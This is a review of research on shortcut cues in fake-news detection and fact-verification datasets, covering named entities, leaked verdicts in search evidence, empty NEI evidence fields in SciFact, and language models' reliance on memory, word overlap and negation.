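González Silot, Montoro-Montarroso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, trained RoBERTa to detect disinformation in COVID-19 tweets and used SHAP to find which words influenced its answers. The classifier relied on names such as "cdc" (the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), but also on markers that stood for web links.

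Both cues are present in the data. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021), the researchers ranked phrases from the same collection, called Constraint, by LMI, the measure that Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER. About 52% of Constraint's posts are real. These are some of the most telling phrases:

| Phrase | Label | Share of occurrences with that label |
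|---|---|---|
| two links in a row | Real | 77% |
| a user's name and a link | Real | 87% |
| states reported | Real | 100% |
| donald trump | Fake | 98% |
| bill gates | Fake | 100% |
| a video | Fake | 100% |

Phrases such as "states reported" suggest that many of the real posts were official updates, which would also explain the links. A classifier could separate these posts from rumours about Bill Gates without verifying either.

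González Silot and colleagues made two changes to the text and retrained the classifier. Removing elements such as links, hashtags and emoticons lowered macro-F1 on Constraint from 98.41% to 97.80%. Replacing names with labels for their type then lowered it further, to 96.34%. The second drop was larger (1.46 points against 0.61), so the names were harder to replace with other cues. But the score of 96% after both changes shows that the classifier could still get most examples right from the remaining text.

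### What a 65.78% gain means

The researchers report that the two changes improved performance on data from other sources by 65.78% on average. This is a relative gain, the rise in a score divided by the score before the changes, so the average depends heavily on the lowest starting scores. For example, a rise from 30% to 60% is a relative gain of 100%, and a rise from 60% to 66% is a relative gain of 10%. These gains average 55%, although the scores rose by only 18 points on average.

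Because no score can exceed 100%, the average also reveals something about where the classifier started. At least one external test must have had a gain of 65.78% or more, and its starting score can have been at most

100% / 1.6578 = 60.3%

A classifier that scored 98.41% on its own dataset scored no more than about 60% on at least one other. A large relative gain from such a low score may still leave a poor classifier. If a test has equal numbers of real and fake posts, a model that gives every post the same label has a macro-F1 of 33.3%. A relative gain of 65.78% would raise this to 55.2%, but random guessing would get about 50%. The size of individual gains is also uncertain. The paper gives one gain as 1.29%, but it should be about 35%, judging by the scores used to calculate it.

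González Silot and colleagues did not test the two changes separately on external data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from names and how much from the other elements. Links may well have mattered a great deal. One of the other datasets, COVID-19 Fake News, had no links, hashtags or emojis left in it, so a model that had learned to treat links as a sign of real posts might label nearly everything in it fake. Removing links from the training data would prevent this error even if every name stayed in place.

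Murayama and colleagues changed only the names, so their work provides a partial check. They trained BERT on Constraint and tested it on headlines from MultiFC, articles about the 2016 US election (Horne17) and articles about celebrities (Celebrity).

| Names in the text | MultiFC | Horne17 | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.2% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Deleted | 53.1% | 58.8% | 57.0% |
| Type labels | 54.3% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
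| People's offices or occupations | 55.6% | 60.7% | 57.0% |

Type labels, the kind of replacement González Silot and colleagues used, changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. Even the largest gain in the table, on Horne17, amounts to two articles in a test set of about 50.

This suggests that replacing names contributed little to the 65.78%, but it doesn't prove it, because Murayama and colleagues used a different model and tested it on different subjects. A name such as "cdc" seldom appears in articles about celebrities, so an association between that name and a label could do little harm there, but it could do much more in another collection of COVID-19 posts. The simplest way to find out would be to test RoBERTa on the same external posts with only the links removed, with only the names replaced, and with both changes.

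### Splits by date and tests on other datasets

González Silot and colleagues measured their gain on other datasets, while Zhu and colleagues split their data by date. Murayama and colleagues did both, so their results allow a comparison of the two kinds of test. The next table shows their results for BERT trained on MultiFC headlines. For the random split and the test on Constraint, the training headlines date from 2007 to 2015. For the split by date, BERT was trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on headlines from 2016 to 2018.

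| Names in the text | MultiFC, random split | MultiFC, later years | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Deleted | 65.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Type labels | 65.9% | 63.9% | 68.0% |
| People's offices or occupations | 67.5% | 66.4% | 68.9% |

Deleting names lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the random split and raised it by 2.0 on later headlines. We would expect this if BERT used links between names and labels that held for a few years and then weakened. The 2.0-point gain was not statistically significant on its own. Replacing people's names with their offices or occupations did produce a significant gain on later headlines, and its accuracy on the random split was slightly lower than with the original text.

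Deleting names raised accuracy on Constraint by 13.4 points. The headlines came from fact-checking organisations and were mostly about politics, while Constraint consists of social media posts about COVID-19. Because of these differences, the result does not establish that tests on other datasets are better at exposing reliance on names.

The direction of the links also counts against that explanation. In MultiFC, 69% of occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake headlines, and in Constraint, 98% of occurrences of "donald trump" were in fake posts. A model that had learned to associate presidents' names with fake news should have done well on those posts. Yet the researchers' examples of errors that disappeared after masking include two fake posts about Trump, which BERT had labelled real when his name was visible. BERT may have learned links with individual names rather than with presidents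 in general, or the masking may have helped for an unrelated reason.

Results for other training sets support the second possibility. When BERT was trained on the articles about celebrities, deleting names raised its accuracy on Constraint from 58.3% to 76.3%, but replacing them with type labels lowered it to 56.8%. Both methods hide the same names, so the large difference between them must come from something else, such as how BERT handles unfamiliar labels or shortened sentences.

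Replacing a person's name with an office can mislabel the person. The method is meant to turn both Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 into "President of the United States", so that a model can apply what it learned about one to the other. The labels come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one published example from 2020, the method replaced the name of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, with the label for Chief Minister of Gujarat, an office he had left in 2014.

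Splitting a dataset by date keeps the source and labelling method more consistent, but the topics still change along with the names. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared random splits with splits by date on four datasets of social media rumours. They kept the training and test set sizes and the mix of labels the same in both kinds of split. The table gives BERT's macro-F1.

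| Dataset | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 87.9% | 52.8% |
| Twitter 16 | 91.5% | 47.2% |
| PHEME | 84.8% | 75.7% |
| Weibo | 91.2% | 87.5% |

Scores on random splits are high partly because people often repeat a rumour almost word for word. In a random split of Twitter 15, 35 of the 149 test posts nearly matched a training post, compared with only 3 of 148 in the split by date. BERT labelled all 35 correctly. But near-copies explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy between the two splits. BERT was right on 102 of the other 114 posts in the random split, or 89%, compared with 57% of all posts in the split by date.

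Names could explain part of what remains, since posts about the same event usually share them. In one random split of Twitter 15, six posts about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker are in the training set and four are in the test set. A model could label those four by recognising Walker's name or the words "driver" and "famous". Mu and colleagues found that classifiers depend on familiar events, but they did not mask names, so their results don't show which words the classifiers use.

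A small drop is just as hard to interpret. In the news corpus that Verma audited, a split by date barely lowered scores because the publishers' house styles stayed the same. Some datasets can't be split by date in the ordinary way. In Twitter 16 and the Weibo rumours, the rumours and the other posts come from separate periods, so Mu and colleagues had to split the posts under each label by date separately. The date alone is then enough to predict the label, and a name that was in the news at the time can be enough too.

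In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by reversing suspected patterns in sentiment, style, topic and the predictability of wording between training and testing. For example, most of the false training texts might be negative in tone and most of the true ones positive, with the opposite pairing in the test set. For comparison, they trained the model on a random sample of the same size. Reversing the link with style lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 97.8% to 14.1% on a set of false statements they had made by changing the answers to questions about the news.

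Accuracy far below chance is strong evidence that a model follows the cue, because a model that merely found the test texts unfamiliar would tend to guess and be right about half the time. Wan and colleagues did not test names, but Zhu and colleagues' Weibo posts would suit the method. Researchers could mix posts from different years, train on mostly real posts about Trump and test on mostly fake ones, then do the reverse with another name. Both sets would contain posts from the same years, so a general change in the news could not explain a low score.

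Replacing the names in a trained classifier's test posts would be even simpler. *LiveFact* (2026) does this for language models that receive evidence, to separate reasoning from memory. For example, it changes "Trump" to the invented name "Wannetta". If a classifier that receives no evidence changed its answer after such a replacement, that would show that the name mattered. The new answer would not necessarily be wrong, because a report that is true about one president can be false about another.

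## Shortcuts in the evidence: political fact checks and SciFact

A verifier that receives evidence can still label a claim without comparing the two, because the evidence alone sometimes predicts the label. Suppose a dataset pairs every claim once with a supporting text and once with a refuting one, and all the refuting texts but none of the supporting ones come from fact-checking websites. The claims don't predict the label, so a claim-only model is right half the time. But a model that recognises the style of fact-checking websites can label every pair correctly from the evidence alone. Researchers look for such patterns with evidence-only models, which they train and test with the claims removed.

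### Google results for political claims

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, used this method on 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC. The evidence for each claim was the snippets (short extracts) from its top ten Google results, excluding results from the website that had checked the claim. They reasoned that a model that really compares claim and evidence should do better with both than with either alone. The table gives macro-F1 for three kinds of model. A random forest combines many simple decision rules based on word counts, and an LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text word by word.

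| Dataset and model | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact, LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| PolitiFact, BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes, random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Snopes, LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Snopes, BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

A model that always predicted the most common label would score about 0.06 on PolitiFact's six labels and 0.16 on Snopes's five. Evidence-only BERT scored highest on both datasets. Only the random forest on PolitiFact met the criterion, by 0.005.

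A model that sees only the evidence cannot be verifying claims. Hansen and colleagues point out that the evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could be the same. The model would then give both claims the same label and get one wrong. Its success on PolitiFact must come from differences between what Google returns for true claims and for false ones.

### How a search can return the verdict

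Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found that leaving out the website that checked a claim doesn't remove other websites that checked it too, or pages that repeat the verdict. For a claim that Google Earth had found a woman stranded on a desert island, one snippet from the website Truth or Fiction called the story a hoax. For a claim about the singer Merle Haggard's will, a Pinterest page attributed the story to "fake news reports".

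Leaked evidence is information that became available only after someone checked the claim or events moved on. A search of the evidence for 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, using the addresses of fact-checking websites and words such as "hoax" and "rumor", flagged about 70% of the claims as having leaked evidence. In a manual check, 97 of 100 flagged claims had leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These results suggest that about 77% of all the claims have leaked evidence.

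Leaked evidence counts as a shortcut here only when a model reacts to a word like "hoax" without checking which story it refers to. A snippet that calls the desert island story a hoax does refute the claim, and a verifier that compares the two should answer Refuted. But for a claim that Cadbury's chocolate eggs contained HIV-positive blood, one flagged snippet was about oranges supposedly infected with HIV. An evidence-only model would treat that snippet as if it were about the eggs.

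Even a verifier that reads leaked evidence properly would have trouble with new claims, because nobody has checked them. For only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims, Glockner and colleagues found refuting evidence that did not depend on a leak. They argue that misinformation often spreads when reliable information is scarce.

To measure how much models depend on leaks, they trained BERT on PolitiFact snippets without the claims and tested it on 2,103 claims that had both leaked and other evidence. Its macro-F1 was 58.5% with only the leaked snippets and 25.9% with only the others. Both tests used the same claims, so differences between claims cannot explain the gap. A claim-only BERT scored 29.5% on these claims, more than the evidence-only model scored without leaks. However, most PolitiFact claims in the test set had leaked evidence, and the training claims probably did too, so a model trained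 only on other evidence might have scored higher on that evidence.

The results for Snopes are less clear. Macro-F1 was about 26% with either kind of snippet, but leaked snippets made BERT predict "false" much more often. With leaked snippets, it correctly labelled 94% of false claims, up from 74% with the others, but only 14% of true claims, down from 33%. BERT seems to have associated signs of a fact check with false claims, even when the fact-checkers had found the claim true.

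### When adding the claim doesn't help

Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both the claim and the evidence exploit a signal in the evidence instead of learning to reason. But their results for BERT on PolitiFact suggest that the model with both inputs didn't fully exploit this signal. It could have matched the evidence-only model's score of 0.359 by ignoring the claim, but it scored 0.292, close to the claim-only model's 0.282.

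The researchers also removed the snippets one at a time, starting from either the top or the bottom of Google's ranking. When given both the claim and the snippets, the random forest and the LSTM quickly got worse, but BERT's score barely changed. BERT had evidently learned to rely on the claim and ignore the evidence, which is a failure to reason but not a case of exploiting the evidence. Poor training could be the cause, since the researchers tried only three learning rates for BERT (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model). The way they combined BERT's representations of the claim and the snippets may also have made the evidence harder to use.

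Glockner and colleagues used a simpler design, joining the claim and the snippets into one text. They also added the titles of the search results, which proved very informative.

| Input to BERT, PolitiFact | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Snippet texts | 35.5% |
| Titles | 48.0% |
| Titles and snippet texts | 52.0% |
| Claim, titles and snippet texts | 52.6% |

With this design, adding the claim improved performance by only 0.6 points. The large drop that Hansen and colleagues found was therefore probably due to their model or its training, but the small gain supports their broader point that a model can do about as well on this dataset without the claim.

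A model can therefore fail the criterion because it did not learn to use the evidence, as may have happened with RoBERTa on Liar-Plus. A model can also meet the criterion without comparing the claim with the evidence. The random forest uses combined word counts from the two texts, which don't record which text a word came from. Yet on Snopes, its micro-F1, which gives every claim equal weight, rose from 0.504 with evidence alone to 0.550 with both. A model can improve this way by combining a cue in the claims with another in the evidence, if each predicts some of the labels.

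*X-FACT* (2021) introduced a multilingual fact-checking dataset and used random search snippets as a control. A model trained on claims with random snippets did about as well as a claim-only model, while real snippets, together with metadata, raised the score by 2.5 points. This suggests that the snippets' content mattered, not just the longer input. But Glockner and colleagues list X-FACT among the datasets with leaked evidence, so the useful content may include verdicts. The Symmetric Test Set, which swaps in evidence that changes the correct label, is still a better test of whether a model compares the claim with the evidence.

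### Giveaways in sources and dates

Evidence can reveal a claim's label without stating a verdict. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise text from fact-checking articles and applied it to the evidence in several datasets. In one of them, FACTIFY, the documents for refuted claims came from fact-checking websites and the others from news outlets. The classifier identified 95.0% of the 8,500 documents for refuted claims as fact checks, but 6.4% of the other 34,000.

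A rule that answers Refuted whenever this classifier detects a fact check would separate refuted claims from the rest with an accuracy of

(8,500 × 0.950 + 34,000 × 0.936) / 42,500 = 93.9%

Never answering Refuted would score 80%. The rule doesn't use the claims, and it might still work if words such as "hoax" were filtered out, because fact checks also have a recognisable style. More recent datasets have similar problems. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports that the evidence in a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims sometimes includes the fact-checker's analysis or even the label.

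Removing fact-checking websites from the evidence does not remove other pages published after the claim. Glockner and colleagues mention a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. Fact-checkers refuted it on 5 April 2018, and she gave birth on 12 April. A report of the birth would give a verifier information that nobody had when the claim appeared.

Lu and Setiawan measured this effect on 2,513 AVeriTeC claims after removing evidence from fact-checking websites. Qwen3-14B labelled 78.2% of the claims correctly with only the evidence known to predate the claim, and 84.4% with all the remaining evidence. But 54% of the claims had no evidence known to predate them, so for those the comparison was between some evidence and none. For the rest, the gain from using all the evidence was 3.1 points. Even that may overstate the effect of later information, because the date filter also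 removed undated pages. On another dataset, QuanTemp++, the gain was close to zero, since 91% of the evidence the model received also passed the date filter.

This kind of leak makes a verifier's scores unrealistic, but it is not a shortcut if the later evidence settles the claim. It is also hard to prevent. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 41% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter directly revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since they were first published. For example, a 2016 article had a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Claim-verification researchers use similar filters, although this study tested forecasting questions rather than fact-checking claims.

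### Empty evidence in SciFact

Careful work on the claims does not prevent such problems. For SciFact, introduced in *Fact or Fiction: Verifying Scientific Claims* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an expert created refuted claims by negating existing ones without obvious words such as "not". A model given only the claims did poorly, which suggested that the negations had not left strong cues.

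Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, found a much stronger cue in the evidence. All 243 NEI examples in Kumar's training data had an empty evidence field, and none of the 765 other examples did, so a model could identify every NEI example by checking whether the field was empty. Kumar fine-tuned three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on these examples. All four models had an F1 of 100% for NEI on SciFact's test examples, where the NEI evidence was also empty.

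These perfect scores distort comparisons between models. The best of the four, Mistral-7B, had a macro-F1 of 88.4%, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, but its lead came entirely from the NEI examples, which had no evidence. The average F1 for Supported and Refuted alone was 82.6% for Mistral and 87.3% for GPT-4o.

NEI is the correct answer when there is no evidence. GPT-4o made mistakes on these examples by answering from memory, for instance labelling the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" Refuted. But models can't learn to recognise inconclusive evidence from examples with an empty evidence field, and such examples don't test whether they can. HealthVer, a dataset of real-world claims about COVID-19, has NEI examples with inconclusive evidence. On HealthVer, the models' F1 for NEI fell to 0.3% for BioLinkBERT, 8.0% for Phi-3-mini, 20.1% for Mistral-7B and 27.5%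 for Qwen2.5-3B. BioLinkBERT labelled 647 of the 727 NEI examples Supported, 79 Refuted and one NEI.

### Where the empty fields come from

SciFact has text for its NEI claims, although Kumar describes the empty fields as a structural artefact of the dataset. Wadden and colleagues' annotators read at least one cited abstract for every claim and chose NEI when the abstract didn't settle the claim. They marked evidence sentences only for supported and refuted claims, since an inconclusive abstract has none to mark. The fields are empty because Kumar gave the models only the marked sentences.

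The other text is usable. Wadden and colleagues trained the original SciFact system's evidence-sentence selector on the cited abstracts, including those for NEI claims. *MultiVerS* (2021) describes a later system that reads whole abstracts. The shortcut therefore comes mainly from how researchers turn SciFact into training examples, though the dataset's format makes the mistake easy. Kumar calls using marked sentences standard practice, so other published scores may have the same problem.

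Removing SciFact's NEI claims can create a new shortcut. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, removed them and combined the remaining claims with claims from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical research. All 1,025 NEI claims in the combined set come from CliniFact, and all 152 refuted claims come from SciFact. Answering Supported for every SciFact claim and NEI for every CliniFact claim would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering NEI. The researchers didn't train their models on this set, but a model trained on it could learn to identify the source and answer this way.

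### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

The drop on HealthVer could have causes other than the empty fields. An out-of-domain test shows that a model does worse on other data, but not why, as with the transfer between FEVER and the Fake News Challenge. HealthVer's claims can be complex, while each SciFact claim states a single finding. HealthVer's refuted claims are also real claims instead of deliberate negations, and *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) describes HealthVer as more challenging than other datasets.

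If two datasets differ only in subject and style, performance should drop by a similar amount whichever one the models are trained on before being tested on the other. If only one dataset contains a shortcut, performance should drop more for models trained on that one. Kumar therefore also trained the models on 1,008 HealthVer examples, the same number as for SciFact, and tested them on SciFact. The table gives macro-F1, with arrows from the training dataset to the test dataset.

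| Model | SciFact → SciFact | SciFact → HealthVer | HealthVer → HealthVer | HealthVer → SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5% | 31.5% | 62.4% | 53.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4% | 36.0% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8% | 43.2% | 53.6% | 37.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 44.4% | 65.2% | 69.3% |

Models trained on SciFact lost 44 to 56 points when tested on HealthVer. Models trained on HealthVer lost at most 16 points when tested on SciFact, and Mistral gained 4. Kumar concludes that training on HealthVer gives robust transfer and that a general change of domain cannot explain the collapse, since it happens in only one direction.

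But HealthVer is a harder test for any model. GPT-4o, which Kumar did not fine-tune on either dataset, scored 32 points lower on HealthVer than on SciFact. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. On HealthVer, the models trained on SciFact scored 10 to 31 points below the same models trained on HealthVer. Training on HealthVer instead of SciFact lowered scores on SciFact by 19 to 49 points. By this measure, the SciFact-trained models no longer show the larger drop when tested on the other dataset.

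Qwen's result is also evidence against robust transfer. After training on HealthVer, it had a macro-F1 of 37.9% and an accuracy of 41.3% on SciFact. Always answering Supported would probably have been more accurate, because 49% of SciFact's training examples have that label. However, Kumar chose the training settings by testing Mistral on SciFact, so they may have suited Qwen badly. Mistral's good result is little evidence of how it handles inconclusive evidence, because SciFact's NEI test examples still had empty fields. Its NEI F1 of 74.3% measures how it responds to missing evidence.

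Separate scores for each label are more informative. The next table compares the F1 for NEI with the average F1 for Supported and Refuted on HealthVer.

| Model | NEI, trained on HealthVer | NEI, trained on SciFact | Other labels, trained on HealthVer | Other labels, trained on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 76.6% | 0.3% | 55.2% | 47.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71.3% | 8.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
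| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 27.5% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 20.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% |

Models trained on SciFact instead of HealthVer scored 37 to 76 points lower on NEI but at most 12 points lower on the other labels, where Qwen did slightly better. A general change of domain should have lowered scores on all three labels, so the fact that the drop is concentrated in NEI, the label with the empty fields, is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the difference between the two directions. Label proportions could still explain part of the drop, because 42% of HealthVer's training examples are NEI, compared with 24% of SciFact's.

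Qiu and colleagues, whose study appeared a month before Kumar's, avoided these complications by using only SciFact and changing only the evidence for NEI claims. They tried the placeholder mentioned earlier, four other kinds of NEI evidence, and a mix of all five. They tested each verifier on 54 examples that two annotators had confirmed as NEI, all with related but inconclusive evidence.

| NEI evidence in training | Test examples labelled NEI |
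|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
| Inconclusive sentences from predictable positions | 0% |
| Unrelated text | 21.6% |
| Inconclusive sentences from cited abstracts | 67.9% |
| Search results that share many words with the claim | 69.1% |
| A mix of all five | 91.5% |

The subject and the other training examples stayed the same, so a change of domain cannot explain the failures. Filling the empty fields with just any text would not be enough, because verifiers trained on predictable sentences did no better than those trained on a placeholder.

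The same training can damage a language model that starts out well. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 96.3% of the 54 examples NEI, partly because it gave that answer too often in general. After fine-tuning with placeholders, it labelled 1.1% of them NEI. After fine-tuning with the mix of all five kinds of evidence, it labelled 85.6% of them NEI and no longer gave that answer too often in general.

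## Large language models as verifiers: memory, word overlap and negation

A general language model can verify a claim from a prompt that contains the claim, the evidence and the possible labels. Without fine-tuning, it has not learned from labelled examples that FEVER claims containing "did not" are usually Refuted, though its training text may have included some of FEVER. But it remembers far more facts than BERT, and a name in the claim can lead it to recall them. Such facts probably helped zero-shot models beat the majority baseline on FactKG by 10 or 11 points without evidence. That result does not show whether they also affect a verdict when the model has evidence.

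### Famous names in texts that lack the answer

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested how much a famous name affects what a model reads into a text. For each of 995 people with widely viewed Wikipedia pages, they wrote short texts about someone with the same name. A model had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, or answer "cannot determine". Some texts contradicted the celebrity's details, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg. Others gave none of these details and mentioned only something like joining a choir.

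Each text also appeared with up to four control names. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name. Since the rest of the text stayed the same, a difference in the model's output between the celebrity's name and the unrelated one should come from what the model knows about the celebrity.

Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. All three recognised at least 93% of the celebrities. When the text contradicted the celebrity's details, none gave the remembered answer. When the text left the details out, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, and never did so for the invented names. For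 example, it classified Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment based on a text about long walks and a vegetable garden.

Names that shared only the first name or surname had no effect, so the effect depended on the whole name. It was stronger for people who had public attention all year (30.7 points for occupation) than for those who had it for a single month (7.3 points). Of the 359 labels that Luna gave without support from the text, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a check against an encyclopedia would have missed nearly all of these errors.

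Adding one sentence to the prompt could make the problem worse. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised Luna's rate for occupation to 29.3%, and threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. A fact-checking prompt that pushes a model to commit to a verdict could have a similar effect.

This task is close to claim verification with NEI evidence. If the claim were "Sheryl Crow is a musician" and the evidence were the text about her garden, the correct answer would be NEI. Luna's results suggest that it might sometimes answer Supported, but Wang and Song did not give it claims to verify.

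The results for contradictory texts are harder to apply to claim verification. A plumber in Winnipeg named Sheryl Crow is presumably not the singer, so a model can follow the text without contradicting what it learned about the singer. Evidence that describes the actor Tim Roth as American creates a harder conflict for a verifier, because the evidence and the model's memory concern the same man.

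The same difference limits one of the two remedies that Wang and Song tried. They told the models that the person in the text might share a public figure's name but was not that figure, which reduced Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero. In claim verification, this instruction would usually be false, since a claim about Shakira is normally about the singer. Replacing each name with a placeholder also reduced these labels to zero, but a verifier would need placeholders that still show which names match.

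### Knowledge that helps a verifier read the evidence

A verifier needs some background knowledge to connect claims to evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give the example of a claim that water boils at 100 °C, paired with a document that puts the boiling point at 212 °F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier, rejected the claim. A model could accept the claim correctly either by converting the units or by recalling the boiling point from memory without using the document. Changing the document to 180 °F would distinguish these two methods, because only a model that relied on its memory would still answer Supported.

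Large language models can judge claims quite accurately from memory alone. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares methods on nine datasets, using a score that combines precision and recall, where 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without evidence. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 69.1 without evidence and 76.5 with retrieved text. So a large model working from memory can outperform a small model with retrieved text, although the small model did better on the multilingual dataset X-Fact (73.0 against 62.8). These scores measure how well a model judges whether claims are true, which is not the same as verifying them under FEVER's rules.

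*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests whether memory takes over when evidence is missing. A model labels a claim and cites the sentences that justify its answer. The researchers delete those sentences, ask again, and repeat this for several rounds. If a₀ is the model's accuracy before any deletion and a₁ its accuracy after the first, measured against the original label, then

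immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, the sensitivity is 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.40. It would be 1 if the model always switched to NEI. Llama-3.1-8B kept many of its original verdicts on FEVER even in later rounds. In one example, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence supporting it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still answered Supported and cited a different sentence.

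An unchanged verdict can have other causes. The model may have cited the wrong sentence in the first round, leaving the real evidence in place for the second. FEVER's annotators also did not mark every sentence that could settle a claim. As further evidence for memory, the researchers report that the neurons most active when Llama used the evidence overlapped by 73.3% with those most active when it answered from memory. The two prompts differed in length and content, which could explain why some of the neurons did not overlap.

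A citation is also weak evidence that a model used its source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) edited retrieved passages to contradict what a model might remember. Of 408 cited statements by Qwen2.5-7B, 35 came from memory, and none of the passages cited for those 35 contained the stated answer. A DeBERTa model trained for natural language inference was barely better than chance at identifying the remembered statements (0.532, where 0.5 is chance), and on average it rated them as better supported than the others (0.329 against 0.214). The paper suggests that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. DeBERTa may then have responded to the shared topic and missed the changed detail, as verifiers often did on the Symmetric Test Set.

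Retrieved evidence can also lower a language model's accuracy. When Usmanova and colleagues added retrieved abstracts to ClimateCheck's claims, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both labelled fewer claims correctly. A model that always answered from memory would score the same with or without the abstracts, so they probably changed some verdicts.

The abstracts did not necessarily mislead the models. The search had found few of the relevant ones, and NEI is often the right answer when relevant abstracts are missing, even though it counts as an error if the claim's label is Supported or Refuted. The results for Llama and Qwen in these studies also may not hold for stronger models.

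### Word overlap in reasoning traces

A general language model can also answer Supported because the claim and the evidence share words. To find out how much of the task is simple matching, Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-4o-mini to verify 30,400 claims from nine datasets and write out its reasoning. They kept the 24,100 responses that agreed with the dataset's label, read 1,000 of them and sorted the reasoning into six types.

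By far the most common way to verify a claim was to find a passage that directly states or contradicts it. In one example, the document contains the claim word for word. Combining information from several sentences was much rarer overall, though one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. Step-by-step checking made up at most about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset.

When a document states exactly what the claim states, Supported is the right answer, so direct matching is not in itself a shortcut. The finding points instead to a weakness in the datasets. A model that only counts shared words would also do well on examples like these, so high scores on them are poor evidence that a model can tell a real match from a misleading one.

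The selection of traces probably exaggerates how common direct matching is. GPT-4o-mini's answer differed from the label in about 21% of the examples, and these may include the ones that needed more complicated reasoning. A written trace also may not show how the model reached its answer. Rao and Callison-Burch's smaller verifier answered the boiling-point claim correctly, but its trace first equates 100 °C with 100 °F and then with 212 °F.

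That verifier, ClaimTrace, is a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 trained on the traces. On general claims, its most common error was answering Supported because of shared words, which occurred in 5.3% of all examples. Failing to combine several sentences came next, at 4.6%. On SciFact, its main error was excessive caution (41.4% of errors), followed by confusion over negation or time (32.8%).

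The percentages for SciFact are shares of the errors, so they cannot be compared directly with the 5.3%. If ClaimTrace had been wrong on 30% of SciFact's claims, confusion over negation or time would have affected about 10% of all claims. Rao and Callison-Burch also identified the causes by examining the errors, without changing the amount of overlap. Most supported claims share words with their evidence, so some of the errors attributed to overlap could have another cause. Swapping two names in the evidence, as in the *Bullitt* example, would test reliance on overlap more directly. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a larger model might make different errors.

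### Attention that works against "not"

Models trained on FEVER learn the shortcut of treating "not" as a sign of Refuted. Language models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the word. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Language Models Process Negation* with 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. Each pair had a sentence with a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the same sentence without it. For each sentence, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, one correct with the negation and the other correct without it. The models often preferred the wrong word for the negated sentence, such as "bird" for an animal that cannot fly.

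To look for the cause, the researchers switched off attention in the later layers, which stopped the last word from drawing on most of the sentence at that stage.

| Model | Without negation | With negation | With negation, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
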